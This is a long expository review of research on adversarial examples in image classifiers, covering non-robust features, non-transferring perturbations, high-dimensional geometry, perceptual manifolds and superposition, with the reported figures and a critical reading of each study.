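In their more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used adversarial pictures as training data. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, chose a wrong label for every training photograph, and ran PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make the network give that label. They stored each altered picture with its wrong label. To a person, these look like normal photographs with incorrect labels. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

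In one version, the wrong labels were chosen at random. In the other, each class was given the label of the next class in the list, so all the birds were labeled "cat" and all the cats were labeled "deer". Both versions were also run on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad categories.

| Training labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet (%) |
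|---|---|---|
| Correct, on unaltered photographs | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random, on perturbed photographs | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Shifted, on perturbed photographs | 43.7 | 64.4 |

In the shifted version, every training picture labelled "cat" was a photograph of a bird with a faint perturbation towards "cat". If the perturbation had only exploited a quirk in the first network's weights, the new network would have learned to detect that quirk, which would not have helped it recognise real cats. Yet it labelled 43.7% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to predict their labels.

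The visible content made the task harder in the shifted version, because a network that learned from the visible animals would label a real cat "deer", which would be an error on the test.

The random version has a loophole because a small perturbation can also pass on information about robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label. The attack then moves it by 0.1 towards whichever label the picture received, which creates a weak correlation that a new network can learn.

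To see how much this mattered, Goh trained a linear classifier on the altered pictures using ten features that he could prove were robust. With random labels it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. With shifted labels it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing. The shifted version therefore gives stronger evidence for non-robust features, even though the original experiment reported lower accuracy for it.

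Eric Wallace raised another possibility, that the new network simply copies the old one, as in distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the experiment works across different architectures, so the new network cannot be copying weights. They accepted that it copies features, but argued that the features used in the perturbations must also work on real photographs, because otherwise the new network would fail on those photographs.

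The account would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar data would share non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on shifted-label pictures built against ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial pictures.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes these results to mean that the features are real patterns in the world, which people may miss because of limits in their perception or thought. It also notes that people can often guess which label a network will give an adversarial image, so the patterns may not be wholly invisible to them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes the vulnerability to networks storing more features than a layer has dimensions.

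### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using features that other networks share. He trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for a change that would make the target network f give the wrong label t while the ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, kept the correct label y:

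min over δ of [ L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y) ]

A real pattern of the target class would probably also influence the other ten networks, so the search avoids such patterns and looks for weaknesses specific to f. Nakkiran then built one shifted-label training set from these perturbations and another from ordinary PGD perturbations, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

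| Measure (%) | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the target network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| New network's agreement with the correct labels, after training on the altered pictures | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| The same network's agreement with the shifted labels | 40.4 | 75.9 |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled their target almost every time, but new networks trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the correct classes. They learned from the visible content, as a person would, and so labeled real cats "deer". Nakkiran had not used these networks to search for the perturbations, so the perturbations failed on networks in general, not just on the ten used in the search.

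He also built an example in which adversarial inputs arise although the data contains no fragile pattern to exploit. The task was to distinguish all-black from all-white pictures with a little pixel noise. A simple classifier can do this perfectly even if an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. Nakkiran gave 10% of the 10,000 training pictures the wrong label and trained a network until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test picture. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, but memorising the wrong labels moved its decision boundary close to ordinary pictures.

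Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had meant to claim only that many adversarial inputs use real features, not that all do, and that removing quirks from networks therefore won't remove the vulnerability. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, because perturbations that don't transfer between networks also don't help a network trained on them classify ordinary images.

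Their evidence on how strongly networks prefer non-robust features was less convincing. They reported that networks trained on their shifted-label images follow the perturbations more than the visible content. Nakkiran's PGD results agree under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, where 33.2% of answers matched the correct labels and 27.3% matched the shifted ones. Under the ℓ∞ budget the preference reversed, with 23.7% matching the correct labels and 40.4% the shifted ones. The preference therefore depends on the attack and its settings.

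Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature, arguing that it makes such features present in every dataset. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that takes the same values on all ordinary pictures. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) similarly adds a useless fragile component to a useful robust feature. The sum counts as useful and non-robust, though its fragile part predicts nothing. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition allows this, but such features could not explain the shifted-label result, because the attack would alter only the useless component and the new network would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong label. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition captures.

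Nakkiran observed that the shifted-label experiment also works in reverse, because the names of the classes are arbitrary. An attacker could slightly perturb every training photograph, leave all the labels correct, and cause the resulting network to give shifted answers. Based on the figures of Ilyas and colleagues, the network would do so on 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs.

### How often attacks use shared features

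Nakkiran had to search for his non-transferring perturbations on purpose. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary attacks produce something similar. They trained four copies of the target network from different random starting weights and recorded the copies' average output for each original picture and its adversarial version. They then measured how far apart the two outputs were and divided by the usual gap between ordinary pictures with those two labels:

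score = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / typical JS for clean pictures with the two labels

F is the average output of the copies, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A score near 1 means the copies also respond as if the picture had changed class. A score near 0 means the perturbation works almost only on its target. Crawford and colleagues call such a perturbation an adversarial bug.

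The attack used 100 steps of PGD against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The last column gives the share of successful adversarial images that scored below 0.10, meaning they hardly affected the copies.

| ℓ∞ budget | Target network's accuracy (%) | Successful attacks with a score below 0.10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

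Almost every successful attack at the usual budget of 8/255 also affected the copies, but most successful attacks at 1/255 did not. Crawford and colleagues conclude that attackers can often exploit bugs with smaller changes than they need to alter real features.

Part of the trend may have a simpler cause, the size of the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that a perturbation that barely fools the network it was made for often fails to transfer to others. A low score at 1/255 could therefore mean only that the perturbation was too small, even if it altered a feature that all the networks use.

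Another test avoids this problem because it compares perturbations with the same large budget of 16/255. Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial pictures, as is common with training pictures. Pictures made with ordinary PGD kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The two kinds of perturbation therefore behave differently, although the score does not measure exactly how common each is at small budgets.

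Training can reduce a network's bugs without making its learned features harder to exploit. Sharpness-aware minimization favours weights that still work almost as well after small changes. At 1/255, it cut the share of low-scoring attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the learned features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network, and at 5/255 accuracy under attack was still only 0.7%. This supports Engstrom and colleagues' argument that a network without bugs would remain vulnerable through the features it has learned.

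### Where non-robust features stop helping

A pattern that predicts labels might be of little use for anything else. Li and colleagues tested this with three ways of training a network without labels. In contrastive learning the network matches altered versions of the same picture, in masked image modelling it fills in hidden regions, and in a diffusion model it removes added noise. They used these methods to train networks on pictures containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, with the features taken from networks trained with labels. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal responses and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on natural pictures.

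On CIFAR-10, the robust features kept at least 79% of the normal accuracy under every method, including ordinary training with labels. The non-robust features kept only 43% under contrastive learning and 31% in the worst case. Adversarial inputs also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network will associate it with a label.

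The comparison with a backdoor goes too far. Learning a planted mark would not help a network classify natural photographs, which do not contain one, yet the networks of Ilyas and colleagues classified natural photographs with accuracy far above chance. The results of Li and colleagues support the narrower conclusion that some patterns predict labels well but do little to help a network learn to fill gaps or remove noise.

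The way the training pictures are made may also matter. Li and colleagues show Tiny-ImageNet pictures that they generated from random noise. A network trained with labels on non-robust CIFAR-10 pictures reached only 45.6% accuracy when Ilyas and colleagues built the pictures from noise, compared with 87.7% when they started from photographs. Some of the poor performance in other experiments could therefore come from training pictures that look unnatural.

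Non-robust features occur in medical images as well as in photographs of everyday objects. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-label experiment on five sets of small medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Networks trained on the mislabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Both figures are averaged over the classes so that common ones do not dominate. Because the wrong labels were random, robust features may account for part of the accuracy, through the loophole that Goh measured.

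Mouton and colleagues also tested what happens when a network relies less on non-robust features. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on clean test images and on images with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions.

| Test | Ordinary network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6 | 76.1 |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9 | 45.8 |
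| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9 | 72.6 |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7 | 60.9 |

The ordinary networks were more accurate on clean images but much less accurate on corrupted ones. On the corrupted pneumonia X-rays, however, adversarial training did not give the best result. Non-robust features would improve accuracy at a hospital whose scanner produces images just like the training data, but might reduce it at one with a different scanner. The experiments do not test the second case directly, since artificial corruptions may not match the differences between real scanners. The researchers also did not train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap.

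### Texture and other shortcuts

These medical networks show shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on data like its training data but fails when conditions change. A shortcut can be visible to people. If most training photographs of frogs have green backgrounds, for example, a network can score well by associating green with "frog", and will then make mistakes on horses in fields.

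Texture is the best-known case. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used an image-editing network to put the texture of one object onto the shape of another, such as an elephant's skin onto a cat. They showed the pictures to people and to networks trained on ImageNet. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%, so ResNet-50 would usually call the elephant-skinned cat an elephant. Because other answers are excluded, these percentages measure preference between the two cues, not overall accuracy.

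Geirhos and colleagues then repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape about 81% of the time and was more robust to several kinds of image corruption. The architecture had not changed, so the original preference came from the training data. Later models came closer to the human preference for shape without this training set. In 2023, Google researchers reported a shape preference of about 87% for ViT-22B, an image model with 22 billion parameters. The 22% figure therefore describes a common image network of 2018, not image models in general.

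A preference for texture also differs from reliance on non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. Elephant skin is plainly visible, and a small perturbation does not turn it into cat fur. A network could prefer shape and still be easy to fool with small changes if it detects shapes through fragile patterns of pixels.

### Removing detail from the test picture

The experiments so far treat non-robust features as helpful on ordinary pictures. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim that these features can also mislead a network on unaltered pictures. They ran ordinary and robust networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and sorted the photographs by which networks classified them correctly. Their main pair was two versions of ResNet-50, one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

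| Networks that gave the correct label | Photographs | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 33,071 | 66.1 |
| Only the ordinary network | 5,002 | 10.0 |
| Only the robust network | 2,140 | 4.3 |
| Neither | 9,787 | 19.6 |

Zhang and colleagues use the term "jammed set" for the 2,140 photographs that only the robust network labelled correctly. The jammed set made up 4.3 to 5.0% of the photographs across the six network pairs in their main comparison, and 3.1 to 5.3% across all 17 robust networks they tested. They argue that misleading fine detail in these photographs, which they call a natural jammer, overrides evidence the ordinary network would otherwise use correctly.

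They tested this with a low-pass filter, which removes high spatial frequencies. After filtering, the ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 31.8% of the jammed photographs correctly, up from zero. On the photographs that both networks had labelled correctly, the same filter lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 100% to 85.1%. The filter corrected the labels of about 680 jammed photographs but caused errors on about 4,900 of the others, so it would not be a useful repair.

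The starting accuracy of zero needs careful interpretation because Zhang and colleagues chose photographs that the ordinary network had labelled wrongly. Its accuracy on them could only stay at zero or rise. Almost any change to a set of photographs alters some of the network's answers, and here every new correct answer counts as a recovery.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose a network is undecided about 1,000 photographs, so trivial details determine its answers, and half of them are right. A researcher collects the 500 errors and makes a harmless change to the photographs that effectively redraws each answer at random. The network now gets about 250 of the 500 right, a 50% recovery, although the change removed nothing misleading. The same change to the 500 photographs it had labelled correctly would make it get about 250 of them wrong.

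Two results suggest that many jammed photographs could be borderline cases like these. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged only about 52% confidence in its wrong answers on them, compared with 66% on the photographs that it alone got right. Also, when Zhang and colleagues cut 2% from the edges and enlarged the photographs to their former size, 738 of the 2,140 left the jammed set and 873 new ones entered.

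The crop therefore removed 34% of the photographs in the original set, but enough new ones entered to make the total slightly larger. Some photographs left because the robust network began to get them wrong, so the ordinary network's recovery was below 34% by an unknown amount. That recovery may still have been not far below the filter's 31.8%, even though the crop brought no overall improvement. Zhang and colleagues interpret this turnover as evidence that jamming is a stable property of the network and the data together, with new jammers replacing old ones, but borderline answers changing at random would produce the same pattern.

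For comparison, Zhang and colleagues do not report the recovery rate for other errors under the same filter, such as those on photographs that both networks got wrong. Those photographs would be an imperfect control because they are probably harder. A closer match would be photographs that one ordinary network gets wrong and another, trained from different starting weights, gets right. If about 32% of those also recovered, selection would account for the whole effect, whereas if only 10% did, misleading detail could account for the remaining 22 percentage points or so.

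Zhang and colleagues also combined the fine detail (high frequencies) of a jammed photograph with the low frequencies of one that both networks had labelled correctly, and checked whether the ordinary network gave the jammed photograph's wrong label. It did so for only 0.17% of random pairs. When they recombined a jammed photograph's own frequencies, the network gave the same wrong label 99.9% of the time, which mainly confirms that the procedure did no damage.

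This is good evidence that the fine detail, unlike a universal perturbation, does not work as a pattern that can be added to other photographs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it misleads the network only when it lines up with the shapes in its own photograph. But the photographs that received the detail were easy to classify, and 85% of them keep their correct label even with no fine detail. The coarse content of the photograph the detail came from may also have made the wrong label plausible, and that content was not transplanted. An ordinary misclassification might fail to transfer for the same reasons.

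The jammed photographs also differed between architectures. For most pairs of architectures, fewer than 15% of the photographs jammed for either one were jammed for both. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied carry over between architectures well enough that one network can learn from perturbations made using another. If those features caused the jamming, the jammed sets should probably overlap more.

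## Theories of why small changes are enough

Experiments on training data show which patterns a network learns, but they do not explain why a small change to a picture can reverse the network's answer. The linear account, in which many small effects add up, explains part of this. Other explanations involve the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the range of pictures that a network classifies as a cat, and the way networks represent many features with few internal units.

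### Error regions in high dimensions

Even an accurate classifier mislabels some inputs, and in a space with many dimensions, these can lie close to nearly all other inputs even if they are a tiny share of the total. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* for an artificial dataset of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Every point on a sphere is equally likely, and the classifier has to say which sphere a point lies on.

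The proof uses the fact that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface is close to the equator, whichever direction is called north. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, the northernmost 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, almost at the pole, so most points are far from it. In n dimensions, the height of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. The northernmost 1% then starts 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.1 away from this northern cap.

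Now suppose the classifier gets every point in the cap wrong and every other point right. No other error region with the same share of the surface is further from the sphere's points on average. The average distance d to the nearest error therefore has an upper limit for any classifier with error rate μ:

d ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above average that a normally distributed value exceeds with probability μ. It is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 5.2 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer slightly more than doubles the distance to the nearest error.

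Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points from spheres in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then ran PGD along the surface of the inner sphere, so that each altered point kept its correct label, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical limit.

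The limit applies only to classifiers that make errors. One of the three designs could learn only ellipsoidal boundaries, which suit this task. With unlimited training data, it separated the spheres perfectly and so had no adversarial inputs. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, so adversarial inputs existed. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the two spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. High dimension therefore does not make adversarial inputs inevitable, but it does allow small changes to reach even very rare errors.

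### From spheres to photographs

The sphere theorem assumes that the data vary equally in every direction, but real pictures do not. Gilmer and colleagues checked how much this matters on MNIST digits, which vary far more in some directions than in others. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow errors to be about five times farther away than they are, so the rest of the explanation has to come from the network and its training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial inputs by itself.

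Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a way around the problem that nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs. They started from a single photograph and added normally distributed noise, so that they knew the distribution of the noisy copies exactly. If the boundary near the photograph is flat, the error rate μ under noise with standard deviation σ per colour value determines the distance to the nearest error:

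d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose a network mislabels 1% of noisy copies when σ is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The nearest error is then 0.23 away. On a picture with 3,072 colour values, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, which is 24 times that distance. A network can therefore be right on 99% of noisy copies and still have an error well within the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. To keep errors outside that budget, it could mislabel no more than about 3 noisy copies in 10 million.

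Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula has to be tested on them. Ford and colleagues measured how much noise caused a 1% error rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. The results for most pictures were close to the formula's prediction. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack on the same photograph found a different wrong label at 0.024, so errors towards one label can be a poor guide to how close the nearest error of any kind is.

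Ford and colleagues also applied a theorem that requires no assumptions about the network, although it concerns the noisy copies rather than the original photograph. At least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The five networks they tested came close to this limit.

If noise errors and adversarial inputs have the same source, a defence that really works should also reduce errors under noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only hidden their gradients, and none improved accuracy under noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception to the prediction, because it became more resistant to small crafted changes but no more accurate under noise. Its boundaries do not fit the flat model, so a network can become more robust without making fewer noise errors.

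These results relate the distance of errors to their frequency. They do not explain why networks make the errors, or why different networks often make the same ones.

### The set of pictures a network labels confidently

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that adversarial inputs exist because networks accept far too many pictures as examples of each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs that it assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

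{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

D is the number of colour values. This set is sampled by running the gradient method for making fooling images up to a million times. Each run starts from uniform random noise and stops as soon as confidence passes 90%.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along their principal directions:

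PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is only 1.5, because one direction dominates. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, but in high dimensions it needs so many samples that it gives only a lower bound.

Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Since CLIP has no fixed classes, they collected pictures whose similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. The table gives participation ratios for networks without adversarial training.

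| Model and pictures | Colour values | Network's set | Natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32-by-32 pictures | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

On CIFAR-10, the neighbour measure gave at least 500 dimensions for the network's set and about 20 for photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many pictures that people would reject. They also reason that a set that extends in almost every direction will pass close to any given picture.

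To make this second step precise, they model the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the space of pictures. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is then

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. With 3,072 colour values and a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, it is about 509, nearly the same as the squared distance of 512 between two random pictures. When d reaches 3,072 the first term vanishes. In a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. (The formula gives about 11 at full dimension, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

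The model reproduces the trend in real attacks but not their size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the largest distance that a budget of 8/255 allows on a CIFAR-10 image.

Salvatore and colleagues then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The more robust networks had sets with lower dimension, down to a participation ratio of about 250. Their sets were also further from random noise, with an average squared distance of up to about 600, compared with nearly zero for the least robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like real horses, dogs and deer, while samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trends in dimension and distance.

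### What the dimension estimate measures

The figure of 3,060 is largely a result of how the samples were made. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so a million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 without any network being involved. A small change to a noise picture is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the samples are still mostly noise. The estimate shows that almost every noise picture is close to pictures the network confidently classifies as cats. This closeness is already a form of adversarial vulnerability, so the high dimension does not independently explain that vulnerability.

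In the CLIP experiment, Salvatore and colleagues included a caption of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", as a control. The set of images matching it had about the same dimension as the sets for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", so this estimate, too, reveals little about what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. The threshold of 0.6 also excludes typical photographs, since a picture of a cat scores only about 0.3 against a simple caption. The experiment does show that an optimiser can make noise match almost any caption, even a meaningless one, far better than a real photograph does.

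A set's participation ratio measures roughly how many directions the set covers, not how large it is. If every sample moved 99% of the way towards their common average, the set would shrink to 1% of its original width, but its participation ratio would stay the same. Whether a set comes near a given picture depends on its size and position as well as on how many directions it covers.

The comparison with people has a similar problem. People still see a cat in a photograph when faint noise changes any of its colour values, so the set of pictures that people call cats also has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense. The claim about exponentially many pictures requires knowing how much larger one set is than the other, and comparing 3,060 with 10 cannot show that.

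Such noise would barely change the participation ratio. If photographs varied equally in 10 directions, adding noise with the same total variance would raise the ratio only from 10 to about 40. A large gap between people and networks might therefore remain on this measure. But a fair comparison would sample both sets the same way, by starting from noise and changing it until a person confidently saw a cat. Salvatore and colleagues used natural photographs instead.

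The correlation across the 18 networks could also arise because robustness causes the lower dimension, instead of the reverse. If a network resists small changes, the optimiser must alter the starting noise more before the network becomes confident. The samples then keep less of the noise and have more in common with one another, which lowers their participation ratio. Robust networks are also less confident in general, averaging 60 to 70% on test photographs they label correctly, so a threshold of 90% is harder for them to reach. This alone would move their samples further from the starting noise.

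Salvatore and colleagues also began from photographs of other classes and moved them towards "truck". The distances were slightly shorter than from noise and varied across networks in much the same way, so the distance results do not depend entirely on starting from noise. Their evidence supports the findings that ordinary networks have confident regions for each class close to both noise and photographs, and that robust networks require larger changes, which sometimes produce recognisable animals. It does not establish that lowering the dimension of these regions would make a network robust. To test that, researchers would have to lower the dimension by some means other than adversarial training and then attack the network.

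### Features that share dimensions

Superposition concerns what happens inside the network, whereas geometric arguments treat the network as a boundary between labels. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in a layer's activity, so a layer would detect fur by how far its activity points in one direction. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores 100 features, their directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others. This interference does little harm on ordinary inputs as long as only a few features are active at a time.

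For features with directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, and activation strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the layer's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The interference with a feature i is the sum of the other active features' strengths, each multiplied by its overlap vᵢ · vⱼ with feature i. One hundred directions in 20 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.2, positive or negative. Suppose an ordinary input activates three other features at a strength of 0.5, with overlaps of 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2. The interference is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1, and the network can learn a threshold that ignores it.

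An attacker can instead change all 99 other features by 0.02 each, choosing each sign to match the overlap. The interference is then 99 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.4. With random signs it would typically be about 0.04. The change has an ℓ2 length of 0.2. If the features did not overlap, a change of the same length made entirely to feature j would raise its reading by only 0.2.

Overlap therefore roughly doubles what the attacker can achieve in this example. The signs add up as they do in the linear account, but here they add up across features whose only connection to the target is a shared direction. The attacker's gain is at most the square root of the number of features per dimension, or about 2.2 with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Several layers could compound this gain.

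### Experiments on superposition

Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is a major cause of adversarial inputs, and perhaps the main one. They used a toy model that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them. The model stores more features when they are rarer, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. They trained 30 of these models on features of varying rarity, then attacked each with input changes of 10% of the average input length.

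Models that stored more features per dimension suffered more damage from attacks. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped where the models arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and an ordinary model had about twice the average interference of a robust one. Robust models also resisted attacks better than expected from their number of features, so how features overlap matters as well as how much.

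Making features rarer also changes the test inputs, which complicates the comparison. Gorton and Lewis expect this change to weaken the trend, since an attacker has fewer ways to affect the model when fewer features are active. The toy model also reconstructs its input instead of assigning a label, so attacks make the reconstruction worse rather than causing a misclassification.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a different toy task, with actual labels, in which small networks learned to pick the class with the most evidence in the input. They could recalculate the correct answer after every attack, so they counted only attacks that changed the network's answer and left the correct one unchanged. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts succeeded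 at any limit on perturbation size. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes rose.

They also derived the most damaging perturbation from the overlaps alone. Perturbations found by PGD pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (random directions score about 0). Whether attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on whether the networks arranged their features alike. Only 5% of attacks transferred when inputs were independent and the arrangements differed, compared with 98% when a strong pattern of correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements.

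The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody has a full list of their features. Gorton and Lewis examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. They trained sparse autoencoders on these networks. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a small number of features. With the same number of features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

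This experiment tests causation in only one direction. Adversarial training changed the networks' robustness, and the reconstruction error changed with it. Gorton and Lewis had no way to reduce superposition in ResNet18 and see whether the network became more robust. Reconstruction error is also an indirect measure of superposition, because activity that varies mainly along a few directions would be easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

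They also counted the autoencoder features active in the last stage of the network. The average was 126 for ordinary pictures and 351 for pictures altered by PGD, which fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features. But the average was only 128 for pictures altered by the one-step gradient sign method. Autoencoders trained on ordinary activity may also describe unusual activity badly, so some of the 351 features may be autoencoder errors.

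Stevinson and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and controlled the overlap between class directions by narrowing the network's last layer. In one example, a perturbation that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions.

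Overlap between class directions is therefore sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge. Features could still overlap in earlier layers, where their main experiments did not measure overlap. The effect can also appear without an explicit bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the effective dimension of the last layer from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

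### Predictions that separate the theories

The theories differ most clearly in what they expect to make a network robust and in when they expect attacks to transfer.

| Explanation | Change that should raise robustness | When attacks should transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Error regions in high dimensions | Fewer errors, including under noise | No specific prediction |
| Large sets of confidently labelled pictures | Smaller or lower-dimensional sets | No specific prediction |
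| Superposition | Less harmful overlap between stored features | When networks arrange features alike |
| Non-robust features | Training data without fragile patterns | When networks learn the same patterns |

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on mislabelled, perturbed pictures, and the networks learned to recognise real photographs. This is the strongest evidence against a purely geometric explanation, because if perturbations merely reached the nearest error region, training on them should not help another network recognise cats. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can explain the result, because the attack combines directions that represent useful features. They did not test this, and the feature account predicted the result more directly.

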